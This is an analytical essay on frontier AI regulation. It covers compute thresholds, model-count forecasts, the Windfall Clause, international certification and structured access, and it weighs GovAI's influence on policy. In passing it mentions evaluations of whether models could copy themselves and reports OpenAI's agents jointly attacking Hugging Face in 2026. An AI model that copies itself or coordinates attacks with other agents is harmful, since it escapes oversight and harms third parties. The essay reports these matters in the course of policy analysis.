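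The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas in which California, New York and Illinois have legislated.

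Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would set only a minimum standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress set a ten-day deadline for reporting incidents, for example, it would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

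Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues described them in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A law also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected pressure from both parties for frontier rules, but thought divided government made the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

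In November, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went beyond anything in these laws by calling for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. This would still differ from a licence if companies didn't need approval before releasing a model.

### How many models will cross the line

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, even if nobody changes the law. Iyngkarran Kumar, a GovAI fellow, and Sam Manning of GovAI estimated the growth in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* in April 2025. They used data on 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 and worked in four steps:

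1. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.
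4. They simulated individual models until each size group had used up its share, and repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times.

One of the main uncertainties was the largest model's share of each year's training compute, which was varied between roughly 5% and 50% in the simulations. If one model uses half of the total, few others can be near its size. The table gives the median number of models above each line at the end of the year, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90% of the simulations.

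| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 trails the number above the European threshold of 10^25 by about two years. The median number above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is 24, almost the same as the number above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the next two years match nearly as well. The higher threshold therefore delayed a European-sized caseload for American regulators by about two years.

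Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023, and the actual numbers all fell within their 90% ranges. They had used data from the same years to build the model, which weakens this support. They also warned that their source leaves out less notable models, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, some of the models they counted will never be on sale in Europe or America.

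They also examined a threshold that rises with the training compute of the largest model, an idea that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed in 2023. If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest model's compute, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But if the largest model grew from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 operations would then be exempt, although it would be just as dangerous as a model trained with the same compute when the rules still applied.

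Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed another answer, which is to regulate large developers rather than particular models or their uses. New York's law combines the two approaches. It covers only developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A well-funded start-up with no product could train such a model and owe little more than incident reports. The law's main penalty clause also names only large developers.

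New York's drafters did address two problems in the July paper. They count the original training together with any later fine-tuning, so a developer who continues training someone else's model seems to inherit the earlier total. They also exclude information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. This prevents a series of models from each escaping by revealing only a little more than the last.

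### GovAI's later proposals

GovAI's researchers have since written more about how a regulator should work than about which models it should cover. In the 2024 chapter that recommended starting with broad principles, Schuett and colleagues compared these with detailed rules, such as a requirement to test every model for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure. Detailed rules are easier for companies to follow and for officials to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality.

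They treated the choice as a matter of degree and made it separately for each of nine safety practices, including testing models, protecting weights and reporting vulnerabilities. For each practice, they asked how specific a requirement could sensibly be and who should fill in the detail. They thought some requirements could already be rules in 2024. They also assumed that frontier developers could cope with some legal uncertainty, and conceded that more detailed rules might be better if that or their other assumptions proved wrong.

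Both the EU and New York have chosen an approach nearer to principles than to specific rules. The law sets a general duty, and much of the detail is in a code or in the company's own framework. A summary every three months provides little basis for the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues wanted alongside the principles, though New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to help its regulator review the frameworks.

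Peter Wills developed the oversight half of the idea for GovAI in 2025. His *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* suggested that supervision might be the best way to manage the risks without stifling innovation. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision by two things governments give supervisors, the power to obtain information and wide discretion in using it, both of which bank supervisors already have.

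Suppose a company reports that its new model passed every safety test. A supervisor asks for the test logs, finds that the company ran half the tests on an earlier version, and tells it to repeat them before release. The supervisor can do this even if no rule anticipated that shortcut. The July paper had included a supervisory authority among its options, but mostly as a body that would punish companies for breaking standards. Wills would rely on the supervisor's judgement for much of what detailed standards would otherwise cover.

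That discretion is also the main danger. The article acknowledges that supervisors sometimes exercise power with limited accountability, and a later forum post that builds on it, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, singles out regulatory capture. A supervisor who spends years working with one company may come to see its problems as the company does. The EU's AI Office already has some of the powers Wills had in mind.

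## Oxford proposals that governments did not take up

Safety standards, model testing and reports to government all became law in at least one jurisdiction between 2023 and 2026. But governments did not take up the Oxford group's proposals on who should profit from AI, how countries could hold one another to common rules, and how people could use a powerful model without owning a copy. Governments rarely explain why they don't adopt a proposal, so most of the reasons given here are inferences from the proposals and from later events.

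### The Windfall Clause

A company that builds AI that can do most jobs might earn a noticeable share of the world's income. In *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), six GovAI authors asked AI companies to sign a binding promise, well in advance, to give away part of any such profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) had presented a shorter version under the same title. The EA Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

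The amount owed depends on the company's annual profit as a share of world output. The brackets work like income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple would have owed nothing in 2018 because its profits were about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one existing company, Saudi Aramco, above the first bracket.

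Their main example is a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

Company directors have to act in the company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to donate windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They assumed a 1% chance that the company would owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060, and discounted future payments by 10% a year. The resulting cost was about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave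 in 2015. The argument is weaker for a company that is closer to success. With a 10% chance, the cost would be about $6.5 billion, which would be harder for directors to justify.

The Clause might also be hard to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it would be binding under American law, but a later legal analysis, *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, raises difficulties with damages and court orders under English law. A company with windfall profits would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and the 2020 report acknowledges that such a company might defeat, bribe or threaten the people trying to enforce the contract.

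Some forms of evasion are easier to prevent. If a company sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe a share of it under the Clause. Attracting investment is a harder problem, because an investor choosing between two equally promising companies will prefer the one that has not promised to donate its profits. The company that signed may therefore fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying the donation in shares and letting the company sell new shares with a prior claim on the profits. They conceded that if the Clause unavoidably created bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

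*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used FHI's 2013 race model to examine whether the Clause could make competition between AI developers safer. In that model, a team takes more care if it minds less about a rival winning, and a share of the winner's profits could make it mind less. With five teams that do not know anyone's capability, including their own, and μ at 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But a winner who gives away 10% still keeps 90%, so the Clause would probably reduce enmity by much less than half. A forum post, *a windfall clause for ceo could worsen ai race dynamics*, raises the opposite worry, that chief executives might race harder if they could decide how to spend the windfall. One reader replied that the 2020 report's sketches give the money to a trust outside the developer's control.

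The Clause was designed to work without a government, but it needed companies to sign it. The report described a global tax on AI profits as politically unrealistic, and predicted that a company would become less willing to sign as its prospects improved. These are forecasts rather than explanations from companies that refused, so it is an inference that the cost put companies off. Lack of contact was probably not the obstacle, because OpenAI helped to fund the report and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address on it.

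In March 2023, *Democratising AI* still presented the Clause as a middle way in case taxes proved insufficient. Work on *New Sequence*, a series about the Clause's legal viability in several countries, stopped that year because of competing research demands.

### Certifying countries

A strict national law may have little effect if a developer can move abroad and still sell to its home market. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), twelve authors, two from GovAI and two from Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them.

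Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the stronger version, a country would have to write these trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Writing the bans into law would make the punishment automatic, so a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it.

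Trager and colleagues based the scheme partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the American regulator can bar a country's airlines if that supervision falls short. Officials can stop an airliner when it lands, whereas products made with AI can be hard to identify. For example, the import ban could cover a chair designed with an uncertified country's AI model, but a customs officer could not tell by looking at the chair that the model had been used. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expected trade controls to need further development.

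They also suggested that the standards might require countries to license large AI projects, the companies doing the training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their example threshold for a model was 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in the July paper.

Each country would inspect its own companies, so foreign inspectors would not see their trade secrets. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Some secrets would still be hard to protect. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the threshold ought to fall too, but explaining why could alert the company's rivals. A government could recommend the lower threshold without explaining why, but other countries would then have less reason to accept it.

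Trager and colleagues said that their scheme did not require a treaty, because countries would comply to keep their access to trade. The need for a treaty therefore probably does not explain the lack of progress. The documented obstacle, again a forecast, is that the most powerful countries have different interests in AI, whereas the nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

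A more basic reason may be that Trager and colleagues presumed leading countries would soon regulate AI themselves, probably through licensing or something close to it. Governments debated licensing but did not enact it, so in 2023 inspectors would have had little to certify. Trager and colleagues also wanted a global summit to start the process and countries to agree on the structure within six months. The governments at Bletchley that November settled for a declaration, voluntary testing and a scientific report.

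*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) proposed a narrower version, under which countries without a certified system of frontier regulation could not import advanced chips. This avoids the problem with the chair, because officials can count chips at a border. The few countries that make the chips would still have to agree.

### Four international bodies

A month earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had described four possible institutions, and the certification proposal is a more detailed version of one of them. Three of that paper's 11 authors, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Trager co-wrote both papers.

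| Proposed body | Purpose | Existing examples | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | ICAO; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | AI changes quickly; countries may not join |
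| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Useful systems may also be dangerous; some countries lack the infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | The physics laboratory CERN | Companies may refuse access; researchers may do more good inside companies |

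Governments created something close to the first body when they commissioned the scientific report at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, had co-written the paper with Ho and colleagues, but ministers did not need Oxford to suggest copying the climate panel, which was already a well-known model. Britain's AISI also does some of the fourth body's work, though on a national scale.

Governments probably started with a report because a country can help write one without committing to change its laws, open its companies to inspection or share its best models. Ho and colleagues documented the difficulty of persuading countries to join a more powerful body, but linking that difficulty to what governments chose at Bletchley is an inference.

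### Use without ownership

Toby Shevlane, who was at GovAI before he joined Google DeepMind, proposed in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) that developers let people use a model in some ways and not others, without giving them the model file, which they could copy. A single company could do this by itself.

Withholding part of a model's release does not work well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. This left some users unable to use it, but others found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot.

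Shevlane wanted two sets of controls. The first covers who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer can turn away customers who plan to use its model to diagnose patients. The second stops users from getting around the first set by copying or retraining the model. Both are easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's computers.

OpenAI already offered GPT-3 in this way. Shevlane attributed the choice partly to commercial motives and partly to fear of misuse, such as mass-produced disinformation. A company can charge for every use of a model that customers cannot copy, which helps explain why companies adopted this approach without a law requiring it.

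Shevlane pointed out that governments could regulate access. The EU and the American states have since made rules about protecting models from theft, but they have not generally banned developers from publishing weights. This is probably because open models, which even the July paper called an important public good, are valuable to researchers and smaller companies. A ban would also have hurt companies such as Meta that released models openly, though both reasons are inferred.

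Companies applied the idea more strictly in 2026, when OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities and Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. Each company decided who got access.

### Teaching AI systems to cooperate

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. For instance, two companies might use AI agents to negotiate a delivery contract. Unless each agent can make a promise that the other can trust, both companies may miss a deal that would benefit them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) drew on seminars at GovAI and on advice from DeepMind's researchers on multi-agent systems.

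This research programme most likely stayed out of the 2023 agenda because legislators could not have required companies to use techniques that researchers had yet to develop, though this is an inference.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) returns to the subject with a focus on its dangers, and cites the certification proposal. OpenAI's agents gave an example of such danger in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face together. Agents that cooperate better could also do more harm together, so a future rule might have to limit some kinds of cooperation.

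### How governments chose

Officials may never have had to decide whether to adopt or reject the Windfall Clause or cooperative AI, because GovAI's Policy Team did not include either among the subjects it chose in 2022. The Oxford group had probably narrowed the range of proposals before ministers became interested.

The American government introduced the chip controls of October 2022 and President Biden's reporting rule under powers it already had, and Britain needed no new law for its testing institute. Cost to powerful companies does not explain well why governments adopted some measures and not others, because the chip controls cost Nvidia and AMD sales in China.

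The Windfall Clause needed companies to sign it, certification needed other countries to join, and cooperative AI needed more research. Governments seem to have favoured measures that a single government could start with its existing powers and knowledge. Structured access does not fit this pattern, because the technique existed and a single government could have tried to require it. The obstacle was more likely disagreement about whether the public should be able to download powerful models.

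## How much credit the Oxford group deserves

Governments did some of what the Oxford group proposed, but that does not prove the group was the reason. Suppose a town council bans parking outside a school and a parents' association claims the credit. A sceptic would ask whether the parents proposed the ban first, whether their letter reached the councillors who drafted the ban, and whether the ban covers the streets and hours they asked for. The sceptic would also ask whether the council would have acted anyway, perhaps because a car had just hit a child.

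Whether research influenced AI policy is a question of timing, path, match and necessity. A paper that nobody had seen before a decision can't have influenced it. A documented path from the research to the decision and a close match between them make influence more likely, although two advisers may have read the same third source. Necessity is the hardest to judge, since nobody can rerun 2023 without GovAI. It helps a little to look at what a government that had the group's advice did before ChatGPT existed, or at whether other governments reached similar rules by a different route.

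### The 10^26 threshold

At least two public documents suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations before the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave it legal force. Matheny, the president of RAND, gave Congress the figure two weeks before the July paper appeared.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Amount of training | Use of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny, to the Senate | 10^27 "bit operations" | Example for compulsory reporting |
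| 22 June | Matheny, to the House | 10^26 operations | Example for compulsory reporting |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 FLOP | Example of a level at which models might be dangerous, with smaller models exempt |
| 30 October | Biden administration | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Compulsory reporting |

A two-week lead is too short to show who had the number first, because the July paper was already circulating in draft. Its acknowledgements list 35 people who commented. Matheny is not among them, but Helen Toner, who had worked under him at CSET, is. Either side could have taken the number from the other, or both could have taken it from somebody else.

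In the July paper, Anderljung and colleagues cited Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, beside the figure of 10^26 operations. They used Epoch's number of operations per dollar to estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million. The citation doesn't explain why they chose 10^26, which they offered with the words "for example" and "say".

Two people could also have reached 10^26 separately by simple reasoning. According to estimates collected in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train. Anyone in mid-2023 who wanted a round number above every existing model would have had to reject 10^25, which GPT-4 had passed. The next power of ten is 10^26, about 4.5 times GPT-4's total, while 10^27 would have been about 45 times as much. Critics have called the figure arbitrary. Using a power of ten is arbitrary, but an adviser who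 had decided to use one and to leave existing models out would have had little choice but 10^26.

The rest of the order's reporting rule looks more like Matheny's proposal than the July paper's. He had asked for compulsory reports on computing clusters as well as training runs, and the order required both. But he suggested a threshold of 1,000 chips, which at 10^15 operations per second each would make a cluster of 10^18 operations per second. The order's threshold was 10^20, a hundred times higher. Its 10^23 figure for biological models appears in neither his testimony nor the July paper, which left narrow biological models to other laws. So either somebody else helped choose the numbers, or RAND changed its advice after June.

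Executive orders do not credit their advisers, so tracing who influenced this one depends on what the people involved have said. RAND acknowledged that it made initial recommendations for some provisions, but a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if his staff did the work. Neither explains the figure, and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* does not say who chose it, though Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told the reporters that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before the order.

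RAND's connection with the order is therefore better documented than the July paper's. The Oxford group has a stronger claim to credit for developing the case for using training compute as a filter than for supplying the threshold. It shares even that credit with Tim Hwang, who had proposed governing AI through hardware in 2018.

### The word "frontier"

In a May paper on model evaluation, Toby Shevlane and colleagues defined a frontier model as one that came close to or exceeded the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differed from other models in scale, design or behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues cited this definition in a footnote to their July paper, although their abstract refers to "what we term 'frontier AI' models", which reads like a claim to have coined the phrase.

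The Oxford group still deserves some credit for the term despite the earlier date, because it also helped write the May paper. But nearly half of that paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind, so a company was involved from the start. "Frontier" was also an ordinary word for the leading edge of a field, so any claim to have used it first is hard to prove. GovAI was not yet using it consistently that spring, when it surveyed experts about "AGI labs". In its annual report a year later, GovAI described the same survey as being about "frontier AI companies".

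The term spread quickly after the July paper. On 20 July, experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used it in advice to the White House. Their *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023) defines frontier systems as foundation models "at the frontier of capabilities and risks". CNAS did not adopt the term independently, since Markus Anderljung and his co-author Tim Fist both listed it as an affiliation.

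Later that month OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. Seven of the July paper's authors listed one of these companies or its research lab as an affiliation, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had commented on the draft. These people could easily have carried the word "frontier" into the companies, but they could also have brought it to the paper from work. The British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In the taskforce's report that day, Ian Hogarth explained the new name by citing "potentially significant frontier risks" and did not credit anyone with the term.

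Governments adopted the word "frontier" more readily than the July paper's definition of it. The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, which is closer to the definition from May. Some of the July paper's authors also preferred a definition of that sort.

The two largest sets of rules, the American and the European, would have applied to the same models if nobody had ever called them "frontier". Biden's order regulated "dual-use foundation models", and the EU regulated general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The July paper, "Frontier AI Regulation", avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it in its draft law. Still, a shared name probably made it easier for officials to discuss a few powerful models separately from the rest of AI.

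### Testing at AISI

People were testing models for dangerous capabilities before Shevlane and colleagues published their framework in May 2023. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether unreleased models could copy themselves and adapt. Heidy Khlaaf had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code, while at OpenAI.

ARC Evals and Khlaaf soon had a direct route into Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. In September, the taskforce announced that it would work closely with ARC Evals before the summit and that Khlaaf would lead its work with the security firm Trail of Bits. Paul Christiano, who had co-founded ARC Evals' parent organisation and run a safety team at OpenAI, joined the taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung's appointment, the clearest Oxford route, came almost eight weeks later, though GovAI's unpublished memos may have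 reached officials sooner.

AISI's tests match the dangers listed in both the May and the July papers. They also match what ARC Evals and the companies were already testing, so the resemblance does little to show whether the influence came through the Oxford researchers or through technical evaluators. Britain did not adopt the May paper's more distinctive proposal, that test results should decide whether a company may continue training or release a model.

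Britain would therefore probably have tested models without the Oxford group. But the two routes partly overlapped, because Christiano had co-written the May paper with GovAI's researchers. The group may also have helped to persuade officials that governments as well as companies should see and use the results. Hogarth gave the reason when he called for a "neutral third party" to do the tests, but he could have got that idea from campaigners for auditing.

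### What else moved governments

Perhaps the strongest alternative explanation is that people had started to use the technology. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and GPT-4 followed in March. Britain offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Two of GovAI's researchers worked in the Cabinet Office in 2022, and GovAI set up its Policy Team that August, but in its March 2023 white paper the government still called specific action on foundation models premature. By June the prime minister had announced a summit on AI safety. Public interest had changed much more than the group's access to government.

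White papers take months to write, so this one may have reflected views from before ChatGPT. That would strengthen the explanation, because it would mean that officials who had heard from GovAI but had not yet seen ChatGPT's success were content to leave frontier models alone. Ritchie and colleagues also describe Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, citing the pause letter when he argued in Parliament that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In his introduction to GovAI's annual report, Ben Garfinkel wrote that policymakers had awakened to AI's possible effects "quite abruptly", and steady persuasion by researchers rarely changes minds that suddenly.

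Company leaders could also offer things that no research group had. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak in May, they could tell him about the risks of systems their own staff were building. By September all three companies had promised the taskforce deep access to their models. Without those promises, its researchers could have tested only what was available to the public. The meeting took place before the July paper came out, and the chief executives supported a summit whether or not they had read a draft.

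The EU had its own reasons to act. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act, including a duty to give information to companies that built products on them, but exempted openly released systems. This was before the July paper and had a different purpose, which was mainly to help those companies. The separate category for models above 10^25 operations came later, so Oxford ideas could have influenced it. Ritchie and colleagues instead attribute it to a trend towards a few systems that use enormous amounts of computing. They worked at GovAI and had good reason to mention any influence from its research, but they did not.

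Other universities had supplied much of the material. The July paper takes its definition of a foundation model from a report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford. Bommasani commented on the draft, as did Hwang, whose 2018 paper came from MIT. Shahar Avin, a co-author, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Without GovAI, governments would still have had the concept of a foundation model, data on training compute, an argument for monitoring chips and a team that knew how to test models.

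Together these explanations show fairly convincingly why governments acted in 2023, but they explain less well why the action took the form it did. Public alarm about ChatGPT could as easily have led to labels on AI-generated text, a liability law or a ban on certain uses. Company leaders had asked for licences, which nobody adopted. A government that wanted to act soon, at little cost to most businesses, needed a way to pick out a small number of models and a list of things to ask of their developers. Anderljung and colleagues had both ready in July, and RAND had both in outline.

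### GovAI's account of its own influence

In its report for 2023, GovAI wrote that expert witnesses had cited the July paper in testimony to both houses of Congress. The witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, who addressed a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, and Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, who testified to a House committee that December. GovAI also listed a citation in the interim version of the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley.

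A citation proves that the witness knew the paper and thought it worth mentioning, but not that any committee member read it or changed a vote or a draft because of it. The witness may have borrowed the paper's definition, used it to support something he already believed, or disagreed with it. Hammond testified after Biden had signed his order, so his testimony can't have influenced it, but Bengio testified three months before the signing, which was early enough.

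The three citations are not fully independent, because two of them involve Bengio, who was already working with the Oxford group. He gave the Senate testimony and chaired the scientific report, which a GovAI research scholar later managed. In July 2023 he also published a paper on international institutions with several people from the group. The citations are good evidence that the paper mattered to specialists, but they do little to show that it reached anyone beyond the group's existing contacts.

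Another claim fails on timing. When GovAI mentioned its paper on identity checks for cloud customers, it described such checks as "now being explored by the US government" and linked to a government notice about checking the identities of foreign customers. That notice is dated 25 January 2021, more than two years before the paper. GovAI did not say it had given the government the idea, but a donor reading quickly might think it had. The paper could still have influenced how officials applied the checks to AI.

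GovAI said that its report on openly released models would form the basis of an OECD report. This is more persuasive evidence of influence than a citation, because an organisation that bases its report on another has used that report's content, while a citation may be little more than a courtesy.

The report also shows that GovAI had much weaker contacts in Washington than in London. Garfinkel and Anderljung met American policymakers in person, and GovAI answered several official requests for comment. But it had no permanent team in Washington and hoped to hire one or two researchers there in 2024, whereas in Britain it had staff on secondment in the responsible department. GovAI's best-documented access was therefore to the government of Britain, which passed no frontier AI law.

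### Who gains from a large claim

Both admirers and opponents of the Oxford group have reasons to exaggerate its influence. GovAI was looking for new donors when it published that report, and donors would rather fund research that changes laws than research that happens to match them. Researchers who have spent years on a neglected subject may also sincerely believe that their work is why governments took the subject up.

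Opponents can more easily attack a rule as the work of a small, well-funded network than as a response to widespread public worry. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to RAND in September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election, and the Senate Commerce Committee published the letter. He called RAND's role "outsized", presented the order as a plan to control speech and repeatedly called the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, the "AI Czar". Journalists benefit from this account too, since an organisation "covertly wielding influence" gave Lazzaro (2023) a better story than one that paid for some fellowships.

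A loose enough comparison can support almost any of these claims. Fox News reported that the order mirrored many goals of effective altruism, citing as an example the idea that society must reduce AI's substantial risks to enjoy its benefits. Almost any government could have written that. In the order's opening paragraph, the Biden administration also listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and reduced competition before national security. Several of these were priorities of people who thought the Oxford group's subject was a distraction.
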